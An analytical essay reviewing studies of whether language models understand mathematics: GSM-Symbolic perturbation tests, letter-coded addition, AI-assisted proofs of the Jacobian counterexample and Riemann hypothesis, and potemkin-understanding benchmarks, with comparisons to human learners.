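Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models. Most models did worse on the new sets, and changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names did. Google's Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87% to an average of 79.1%, and Microsoft's Phi-2 from 53% to 41.4%. OpenAI's stronger models changed less, with GPT-4o going from 95% to 94.9% and o1-preview from 96% to 92.7%.

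Scores also varied from set to set, with a gap of more than 12 points between Gemma2-9b's best and worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a pupil with genuine understanding wouldn't vary like this when only the names changed, and they concluded that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. But they didn't test any pupils. Siegler and Pyke's pupils scored 21 points lower on multiplying fractions when the denominators were equal. New names and numbers caused a smaller drop than that in 24 of the 25 models. The problems were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Mirzadeh and colleagues expected too much of pupils.

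Some variation is also inevitable. If a solver gets each of N problems right with probability p, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the number of right answers is

√(Np(1 − p))

If a solver is right 90% of the time, the standard deviation of its score on 100 problems is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = √9 = 3. It will typically score from 87 to 93, and occasionally below 84 or above 96, with no change in its ability. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov raised this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR.

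For Gemma2-9b, which averaged 79.1%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The best and worst of 50 sets would then be about 18 points apart, so the actual gap was, if anything, small. The gap can be smaller than the formula predicts because problems are not equally hard. For example, a model that always solved 90 of the templates and never solved the other ten would score 90% on every set.

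The score on the 100 original problems is also subject to chance. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this, only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems, and one did significantly better. They found weak evidence of a decline across the models as a group. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under these assumptions, but they prefer different ones. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) add that the usual error bars are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

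The new problems were also slightly harder, because they contained larger numbers. One original problem is about 62 toys, but its template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Using a separate test of plain addition, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the problem's calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers like the original ones, and 82.1% of the time with the template's. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost across all the templates, although this template may not be typical. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that numbers were larger across the whole collection. They retested 20 of the models and found a significant change in 8.

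Making the problems longer had a bigger effect. In one template, the solver works out the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A longer version adds another price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills. Gemma2-9b-it scored 41.8% on these longer problems, while o1-preview scored 94%. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought Gemma's decline fitted their pattern-matching account, but pupils would also do worse on longer problems.

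### Five small kiwis

Chance can't explain the errors models made when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence or clause to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five and answered 185. In another, Liam's shopping costs $291 at today's prices. The irrelevant detail was that prices were 10% lower last year, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

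When problems included an irrelevant sentence, GPT-4o scored 63.1%, o1-preview 77.4% and Phi-3-mini 18%. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without that sentence generally didn't help. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse.

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. But a model might also treat the small kiwis as relevant because people usually mention only details that matter. The French pupils who calculated a captain's age from his sheep and goats may have used those numbers for a similar reason.

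*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant sentences, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new sentences for 945 problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each sentence was irrelevant. On the full set, accuracy fell sharply, as it had in 2024. On the 117 problems whose sentences passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 2 points, which could easily be chance. One of the sentences that passed was "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls". When a more lenient judge kept 36% of the sentences, there was still no measurable drop.

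GPT-4o was the same version that Apple had tested, so better models can't be the whole explanation. The models evidently responded to what the sentences said and ignored those that clearly didn't matter. Some of the rejected sentences could change the answer, such as one saying that a review had changed some three-point baskets to two-pointers. Others shouldn't mislead a careful reader, such as one giving last month's sale price, which is no more relevant than last year's prices were in Liam's problem. So ambiguity probably explains much of the original drop, but not all of it.

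Other tests of 2026 models also found that the effect depends on the kind of change. *TEMPER* (2026) reports that rewording problems in emotional language lowered the scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and o3 by only 1 to 3%, which was not statistically significant. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), researchers altered problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination in 13 ways. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, which the researchers call an anomaly.

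All the models in that benchmark did fairly well on changes of wording that the researchers call semantic substitutions. Open models did much worse when the researchers distorted the text or encoded it visually, and some scores, including Qwen3's, fell to zero. A person who can't decipher a scrambled question will also fail to answer it, however good she is at mathematics.

### Adding in a secret code

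In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced digits with other symbols. In one version, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stood for the digits 0 to 9. The model received a table of the sums of all pairs of letters, instructions for adding column by column and two worked examples, much like Levesque's pamphlet in unfamiliar signs. To add 68 and 57, for instance, the model has to work out er + vy. The table gives r + y = dv, so the model should write v and carry d. Then e + v = dd, and adding the carried d makes da. The answer is dav, or 125.

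The numbers had up to 20 digits. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 99.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 0.6 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that models add by matching patterns and have not learned the rule. A program that followed the pamphlet would have scored 100% in both columns, so these models were certainly not doing that. But slips add up in long calculations, so a solver that gets each column of a sum right 80% of the time will get only 11% of ten-column sums right. Models also read text in tokens, so a string like "dcce" may not reach them as four separate letters.

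Another experiment gives better evidence that the skill depends on familiar digits. When Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on sums written in letters, it learned to solve 31% of them, but its score on ordinary addition fell from 83% to zero. A child who learned to add in a secret code would be very unlikely to forget ordinary addition. Many models were also worse at adding numbers of 4 to 6 digits than numbers of 8 to 10 digits. Slips alone can't explain this, because longer sums give more chances to slip.

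The researchers also checked whether models that got A + B right got B + A right too. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it got A + B right and B + A wrong for 13,324 of 50,000 pairs, or 27%. The model got only 43% of its sums right altogether, so even if its errors had nothing to do with the order, this would happen for about 0.43 × 0.57 = 25% of pairs. The 27% is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't learned that order doesn't matter in addition.

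Repeating the sums helps to separate these explanations. When the researchers let Llama-3.1-8B vary its choice of tokens and try each sum ten times, only 6 pairs showed the same failure every time. But the larger Llama-3.3-70B failed consistently on 1,771 pairs, far too many to be random slips, so the order of the numbers mattered for those sums. Order can matter to people too, because a child who counts on from the first number finds 2 + 9 harder than 9 + 2. Unlike the model, an older child can make the sum easier by using the fact that both orders give the same answer.

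### A spade for an arrow

The shape of a sign matters even less in formal logic than in arithmetic. Logicians write P → Q for "P implies Q", but any other sign would do as long as the axioms and rules stayed the same. In *An in-depth human study of the mathematical reasoning abilities*, Dias-Alexiou, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo (2025) replaced the arrow with ♠. They gave five language models the axioms and the rule that one may infer Q from P ♠ Q and P. One of the two tasks was to prove that P ♠ R follows from P ♠ Q and Q ♠ R.

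Claude 3 Opus did best of the five models. When given only the axioms it needed, it got 87% of proof steps right with the arrow and 72% with the spade. When it had to choose from all 14 axioms, it got 67% right with the arrow and 33% with the spade. The three small open models got at most 10% of the steps right even with the arrow, so their scores could not fall much further.

These figures are rough, because each comes from six proofs and one of the researchers marked them all. The models, which also included GPT-3.5, are now far behind the best ones. Even so, the unfamiliar spade sign apparently hurt Claude's performance more when Claude also had to search for the right axioms. People also find it harder to do two unfamiliar things at once, but no group of logic students took the same test, so nobody knows how much the spade would have hurt their performance.

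The models also tended to follow the instruction to use only the axioms and rules provided better with the spade than with the arrow. Dias-Alexiou and colleagues think the usual notation led models to recall material from other proofs, and the spade made this less likely. If so, the models relied partly on recall when the notation was familiar, but Claude kept some of its ability without it.

### Nonsense that models can read

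Models can still interpret text when some familiar symbols are missing. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave models texts with nonsense words that kept the word order, the grammatical endings and small words such as "the" and "with", and the models recovered much of the meaning. Some of the texts were only hours or days old, so the models couldn't have seen them in training.

One was a sports report about an American footballer who had made "88 receptions for 884 yards". The altered version read "88 plonges for 884 spelchs", which Gemini 2.5 Pro translated back correctly. The numbers and grammar were enough to suggest football, which helped with the rest. But Gemini got both teams wrong, and it said the player had been "put on waivers" when the original said he had been underpaid.

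In another text, someone in the Netherlands asked whether a kind of bacon they had bought was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned this into a question about the seasoning MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef and got nearly all the other details right.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas report that people seem to be worse at this than models, though they give no scores for people. People are probably better than models at addition in letters, since most adults with the table, a pencil and enough patience could work out er + vy.

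The models' success with nonsense words suggests that their trouble with letters that stand for digits doesn't come from a general inability to recognise structure in unfamiliar symbols. But a passage of English offers dozens of clues to the same meaning, and a small error does less harm there than in a calculation.

### Missing methods and unreliable ones

Two pupils can lose the same number of marks for different reasons. One doesn't know how to solve the problem, while the other knows how but makes arithmetic mistakes. A teacher can tell them apart by giving both a calculator, which will help only the second pupil.

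Długosz and colleagues did something similar with the eight models whose scores had changed significantly on problems with new names and numbers. When they asked the models to write a short program and had a computer run it, Phi-2's drop disappeared, which suggests that it had been using the right method but getting the arithmetic wrong. Gemma-2b did equally well on old and new problems when it first listed the known and unknown quantities, so it had probably been mixing up what each number referred to. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, a model with special training in mathematics, did worse on the new problems only when given worked examples in the original style. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find for these two was that they were repeating patterns from their training.

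Only this last explanation fits the original claim about pattern-matching, and it applied to two of the 20 models. Długosz and colleagues admit that they inferred all these causes from the models' answers. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) likewise says that tests with irrelevant sentences show that a model fails but not which part of it is responsible.

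A low score can also be evidence of a method. Someone who guessed the sum of two three-digit numbers would be right about once in a thousand times, so even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 7.5% on sums in letters can't be luck. It could evidently use the table, but not reliably. On the ability account, reliability is part of understanding, so an unreliable method shows some understanding, but less than a reliable one. A drop in score therefore counts against a solver's understanding even when it doesn't show that the method is missing.

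If the score doesn't drop on altered problems, the solver probably has a general procedure, but may still have only what Skemp called instrumental understanding of it. To find out, a teacher has to ask something the procedure doesn't answer, such as why it works.

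## What do machine-found proofs of open problems show about understanding?

A model that solves a school problem with new numbers may have learned the method from thousands of worked examples. An open problem has no known solution for a model to learn from. Since 2025, language models have gone from competition problems to some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### From the Olympiad to Erdős

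The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each year, but the people who write them know the solutions. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. People chose the problems and marked the proofs. According to *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, Lampinen wrote at the time that there was "still a big jump" from Olympiad problems to research.

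In May 2026, a general-purpose model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with the right spacing does well. For example, 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², so if neighbouring grid points are 1/√65 apart, a point 8 steps across and 1 up is one unit away, and so is a point 7 across and 4 up. Counting all directions, each point well inside the grid has 16 partners. Erdős, who came up with the grid construction, conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the best grids, and the model showed that some do.

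### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomial formulas to move every point of a space. A map's Jacobian measures how much the map stretches or shrinks tiny volumes near each point. Where the Jacobian isn't zero, the map can be undone locally. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that, under the conjecture, a map whose Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere can be undone as a whole by another polynomial map, so no two points can land in the same place.

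With one variable this is easy, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line, such as 2x + 5. It is less obvious with more variables, because something can be smooth everywhere and still overlap itself, like a ribbon wound twice round a drum.

According to 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), a Chinese news report, the mathematician Akhil Mathew asked his friend Levent Alpöge on 19 July 2026 whether there might be a counterexample. Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, gave the problem to the company's model Claude Fable. While the World Cup final was on, Claude found a map that sends (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R). With u short for 1 + xy, its formulas are

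P = u³z + u(1 + 3u)y²

Q = y + 3x(u²z + (1 + 3u)y²)

R = x(5 − 3u − x²z)

Its Jacobian is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1), (½, −3, 26) and (−½, 3, 26) all to (−1, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point, for example, u = 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, so P = −26/8 + 9/4 = −1.

Polynomials and determinants are undergraduate material, and looking for a counterexample was Mathew's idea. Only the map was new, but finding it by trial and error would have been hopeless. Three polynomials in three variables, each of degree up to 7, have 360 coefficients in total. If each coefficient is a whole number from −12 to 12, there are about 10⁵⁰³ possible maps. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, wrote that the construction looked "like a massive miracle".

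A simple symmetry explains why the map sends some different points to the same place. Reversing the signs of x and y leaves xy unchanged, so P stays the same while Q and R change sign. If Q and R are both 0 at (x, y, z), the map must therefore send (x, y, z) and (−x, −y, z) to the same place, as it does with (½, −3, 26) and (−½, 3, 26). Someone who sees this knows more than someone who has only checked the arithmetic, though the symmetry doesn't explain why the Jacobian is constant.

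It isn't clear whether Claude used this symmetry. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao complains that current tools are "very opaque about their process".

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. If true, it limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that, from x = 2,657 onwards, the formula's estimate of the number of primes below x is never wrong by more than √x ln x / (8π), which is about 550 when x is a million.

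On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. He chose the approach, which adapts an argument Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s. Stepanov's argument was for a relative of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. He built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every point he wanted to count. If the polynomial has degree 100 and each point counts as a zero five times, there can be at most 20 points.

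Repeated zeros depend on derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. Claude suggested imitating each repetition with a "theta lift", a known operation in number theory, and chaining together a huge number of them. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote, and admitted he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved.

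The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, so the main remaining risk was that it proved something other than the Riemann hypothesis. But the hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted the wording. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it. So Tanswell and Berg's worry that a model might mistranslate a theorem into Lean doesn't apply here.

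In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports his own checks of the proof and the checks of a much shorter version. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted the shorter version on 25 November. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and it passed all the checks the next day.

### Is recombining known methods original?

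Nobody could have recalled a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there wasn't one. Recall is harder to rule out for obscure problems, since an "open" problem may have a forgotten solution in an old paper. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains that announcements of AI successes often don't disclose how much the existing literature helped or how many attempts failed.

Tao's essay points to a more careful test, the First Proof project. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but whose solutions had never appeared online. Four AI systems tried them, and experts refereed the answers. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced an acceptable proof, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

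Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks it was reasonable to suspect from the earlier results that AI solves only the famous problems that happen to suit it. That suspicion is harder to maintain about the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

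None of this rules out recombination, meaning combining known methods in a way that nobody has tried. The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no fundamentally new mathematics in it. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of moves. The comparison seems doubtful, because a proof has no short list of possible next steps like the few dozen legal moves in a chess position. The solver therefore needs some idea of which steps are worth trying.

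In March, Tao said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. He may turn out to be right about the new connection. In October, he said that AI still couldn't tackle the hypothesis, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

If recombination doesn't count as original, a good deal of celebrated human work doesn't either. Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, mentions that he tried for years to find the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions before Maryna Viazovska solved the problem. He and Noam Elkies had shown in 2003 that a function with certain properties would settle it. Viazovska built the function from modular forms, which mathematicians had studied since the nineteenth century, and won a Fields Medal. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026),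 in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the Riemann proof to Move 37, with which the program AlphaGo surprised the Go world in 2016. The move was original because of where AlphaGo put the stone, even though putting a stone on the board is the most familiar thing in Go.

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, thinks current models lack a further kind of originality. Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. But some of these equations, such as x⁵ = 2, can be solved using roots, while others, such as x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, can't. Évariste Galois explained the difference by associating each equation with a group of permutations of its solutions. No collection of examples would have produced that idea, because it needed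 a new kind of object.

The Jacobian counterexample fits Gangloff's view, since it is a single example of a kind that mathematicians already knew how to describe. The Riemann hypothesis covers infinitely many cases, so no example could have proved it, but the proof doesn't seem to have needed a new kind of object either. But Gangloff concedes that his claim depends on the unproven premise that current models only recombine and search. Very few mathematicians have invented anything like the concept of a group, so a model's failure to do so is weak evidence that it doesn't understand the mathematics it uses.

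### A proof that nobody has read

Whether Claude understands the proof is a different question from whether the proof gives people any understanding. A student can recite a proof she doesn't understand and still enlighten the class, and a mathematician can understand a proof that nobody else can follow.

At first, people learned very little from the Riemann proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge published no ordinary paper. He said that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and the real length was about 60,000.

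The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be shareable and intelligible. They think proof is special because mathematicians can check it without taking anybody's word for it. For most of history, they could do this because proofs contained ideas that people could grasp and pass on. A formal proof can establish that a theorem is true without giving anyone such ideas.

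De Toffoli and Duede are right that most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis today are relying on other people and on programs. But they also say that mathematicians have to trust one another when they use results from outside their own field, and that published proofs are often full of gaps and small mistakes. Intelligibility also comes in degrees. Someone reading a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 16 years to get through the original Lean code, but less than a month for the short version.

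Stepan Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, starts from a different definition of proof, which David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. By this definition, the Lean code is a proof, while nearly every proof in a mathematics journal is only a sketch of one. Nesterov points out that people already accept programs that nobody understands, such as neural networks that can beat a grandmaster at chess although no one can find the chess insight in their weights.

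It seems clearer to say that Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and that people don't yet understand why it is true. If a proof also had to be intelligible, we would have to call the hypothesis unproved, although no one could reasonably doubt it.

Proofs written for human readers can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo hurriedly released a 940-page proof of his own, written without AI. McBurnett says that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 false statements and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

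### Digesting a proof

Tao also considers a proof "incomplete" if no person can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. He thinks authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. By that standard, Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was incomplete.

Tao argues that mathematicians have many goals, such as solving problems, developing techniques and training students, and that progress on one used to bring progress on the others. People had to learn something to solve a hard problem, so counting solved problems was a fair way to measure understanding. AI can now pursue solutions without advancing the other goals, so the count is no longer a good measure. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first with a proof and more for digesting it, which includes explaining it, refereeing it and working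 it into the textbooks. Once this is done, a theorem should have "its right proof rather than its first proof". In *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), he again criticises the "excessive emphasis" on having AI solve open problems automatically.

In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, known for his mathematical videos, proposes that a good "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit comparable to that for solving an open problem. Such explanations would address Poincaré's complaint about proofs whose steps seem to come from nowhere. A motivated explanation of the Jacobian counterexample, for example, would have to show how someone could have thought of its three polynomials.

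People began to make sense of the Riemann proof within days, mostly with the help of AI. Michael Rubinstein published a 265-page guide to it, written with three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't prove any of them. Jimmie Adriazola had Claude draft a readable 73-page account that identifies the steps it takes on trust. The company Axiom extended the method to families of other number systems, though its result still depends on three published theorems. The proof gave people almost no understanding on 20 November but had given them some by the end of the month, although the Lean code proved the same theorem throughout.

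### Can a prover understand what it explains badly?

Cohn writes that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions to people, and that these are different skills. So a bad explanation may come from someone who understands the mathematics well. Jean Bourgain surely understood his own proofs, but Tao's essay includes a page from a 1991 Bourgain paper that Tao covered in frustrated notes when he was young. After working through several such papers, Tao came to understand how Bourgain thought and started looking for more of them.

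Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki, whose claimed proof of the ABC conjecture other mathematicians have not been able to follow fully. If the proof is valid, Cohn says, Mochizuki achieved something magnificent by himself but added little to what mathematicians as a group understand.

There is some evidence that Claude is in a similar position. It proposed the chain of theta lifts while the argument was still incomplete, so it wasn't just filling in routine steps of a finished plan. It also helped cut the proof to a small fraction of its length, which is difficult without some grasp of what each part is for. Both count towards understanding on Avigad's ability account.

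But models explain badly in a different way from Bourgain. An expert who is hard to read usually skips what seems obvious to him. Tao finds that AI-written mathematics dwells on trivialities and passes quickly over the new and interesting parts, or even obscures them. According to Alpöge, Claude's long write-up of the Riemann proof opened by observing that a number other than ½ is either more or less than ½. This counts against understanding more than Bourgain's terseness does, because knowing which steps matter is part of understanding a proof.

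Even this evidence is uncertain. The programs that mark a model's answers in training can't reliably judge whether an explanation is clear, so a model may be able to identify the important step without having learned to point it out. Claude also wasn't solely responsible for the length of the original proof. Alpöge wrote that he had been reckless with it and expected most of it to be unnecessary.

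A model's later explanation of the proof may not help settle the matter either. In a new conversation, the model usually has no memory of finding the proof and has to work from the text. Adriazola's account is readable, but he directed Claude's drafting, so it is hard to tell how much of the clarity is Claude's. It would be more informative to ask a model, without hints, which steps would fail if the theorem's assumptions changed.

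### What current systems still do poorly

In September 2026, Cohn described AI solutions as often cryptic, messy and poorly motivated, with elaborate calculations and needless complications. Human mathematicians also produce such drafts, he says, but try hard to improve them. Reading one carefully can take a very long time, and the reader gets little credit for it.

*This is normal bad work* (Sophie Huiberts, 2026) makes similar complaints about the results that OpenAI released in bulk that October. The company had split 372 results over 719 documents. Some contained errors serious enough for a journal to retract them, and the documents often did not credit the people whose ideas they used. Huiberts considers this ordinary bad work by the standards that already apply to people, who are supposed to say which steps of a proof are new and which are well known.

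Failing to credit earlier work is partly bad manners, which OpenAI's staff could have corrected before publishing. But it may also show a lack of understanding, since most mathematicians would expect someone to know what is new in her own proof. Tao likewise finds that AI-written papers often don't place a result in the existing literature or give an overview that would help a reader decide whether to read on.

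There is also less evidence that models can choose good problems. Mathew suggested looking for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and Alpöge decided which approach to try on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge thinks the difficulty of the Riemann proof shows that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. If he is right, somebody still has to find those concepts, and nobody yet knows whether a model could.

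## Can the same test judge a person and a machine?

A mathematics exam may have only twenty questions, but examiners use it to judge how a pupil would do on thousands of others. This usually works because people's abilities tend to go together. A pupil who can work out 3/5 × 4/5 and explain why the answer is less than 3/5 can almost certainly work out 2/7 × 3/7. People's mistakes also follow a few familiar patterns, and an experienced examiner knows most of them.

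Suppose every pupil multiplies fractions either correctly or by keeping the denominator whenever both fractions share one. Both methods give 2/12 for 2/3 × 1/4, so an examiner can't use that question to tell which method a pupil used. The single question 3/5 × 4/5 is enough, because the correct method gives 12/25 and the other gives 12/5.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such an exam is poor evidence about a machine whose mistakes are not human ones. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f, which gives 1 for every example that the solver would accept and 0 for every other. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of all interpretations that people have in practice. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S for which

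if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Anyone who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have the right concept, but this holds only for interpretations in F, the set of ways people understand or misunderstand the concept. A machine might multiply fractions correctly except when a numerator is 17. It would still pass the exam, because pupils don't make that mistake and so examiners don't check for it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

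The odd function resembles Kripke's quus, but the claim here is that real models have such functions, and researchers can test that. The argument makes people seem more consistent than they are, because it gives each person one fixed interpretation. Most of Siegler and Pyke's pupils switched methods between nearly identical fraction problems.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly answered that its own words didn't rhyme. They think no person would give this combination of answers.

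To find out how common such failures are, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce their own examples and edit existing ones. Even when a model had defined the concept correctly, it failed about 40% of both the production tasks and the editing tasks. The published failure rate for judging examples is 55%, but that figure is doubled so that pure guessing would count as 100%. The models misjudged about 28% of the examples.

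*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to this doubling and halves all three rates. But Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only the rate for judging examples, so the other two should not be halved. The post's better objection is that students also memorise definitions they cannot use. Peter Burney's class knew the formula for the area of a rectangle and still gave the area of a field in the wrong units. In mathematics, at least, a correct definition has never been enough to show that a person understands a concept.

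Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept this. They say one might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until she has applied it a few times. So they also required a model to judge several examples correctly before crediting it with the concept, and found that this made later success only slightly more likely. They defined success as ten further correct answers, which is demanding because a solver who is right 90% of the time would get ten in a row only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

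They also didn't give the tasks to a comparison group of people. They judged that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, and published examples to support this. That may well be true of the rhymes, but without a comparison group we don't know how much worse the models did than an ordinary class would have.

Another test needs no comparison with people. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, had to classify it. On average, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. However, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the models had to write new questions, answer them and grade the answers, so training in reasoning didn't remove every inconsistency.

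In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) adapted the design for newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which each example shows a coloured grid before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues added five other tasks for each rule: writing a program that carries it out, judging whether new examples follow it, inventing an example, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from a finished grid.

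The five models solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five additional tasks on only 21% to 58% of them. The models passed all five tasks on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand.

Part of this drop is expected because passing five tasks is harder than passing one. To measure the rest, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every task. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tasks once each, and in 20.2% when given one typical task five times. Varying the task therefore exposed more failures, but repeating one task would also have exposed most of them.

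The models' abilities were also partly correlated. On the older puzzles, each model passed all five tasks 7 to 19 percentage points more often than it would have if success on each task were independent of success on the others. This is partly because some puzzles are easy in every form, but the same is true of exam questions for people. An exam is therefore still evidence about a model, though the examiner needs more questions and more kinds of question.

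### Standards that people would fail

We can also judge a machine too harshly. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, points out that psychologists have made this mistake with animals. Some studies compared children sitting on a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger behind Plexiglas, and treated the difference in scores as a difference in intelligence. Buckner calls the underlying bias "anthropofabulation", which means defining an ability by how humans do it while exaggerating how well humans do it.

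ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC tests, for example, describes its puzzles as 100% solvable by humans. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried the private puzzles in the first version and scored 97% and 98%, and at least one of them solved each puzzle. For the second version, between two and ten people tried each puzzle and at least two solved it. These are reasonable ways to check that a puzzle is fair, but they show what a group can solve between them. The average person scored 64% on a public set of the original puzzles.

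Buckner similarly notes that, in experiments, ordinary students rely on perception and pattern-matching in mathematics more than one would expect from reflection alone. If "real" mathematical thinking excludes these, many students don't do it either. If critics adopt a stricter meaning of "real" each time a machine passes a test, no result could change their minds.

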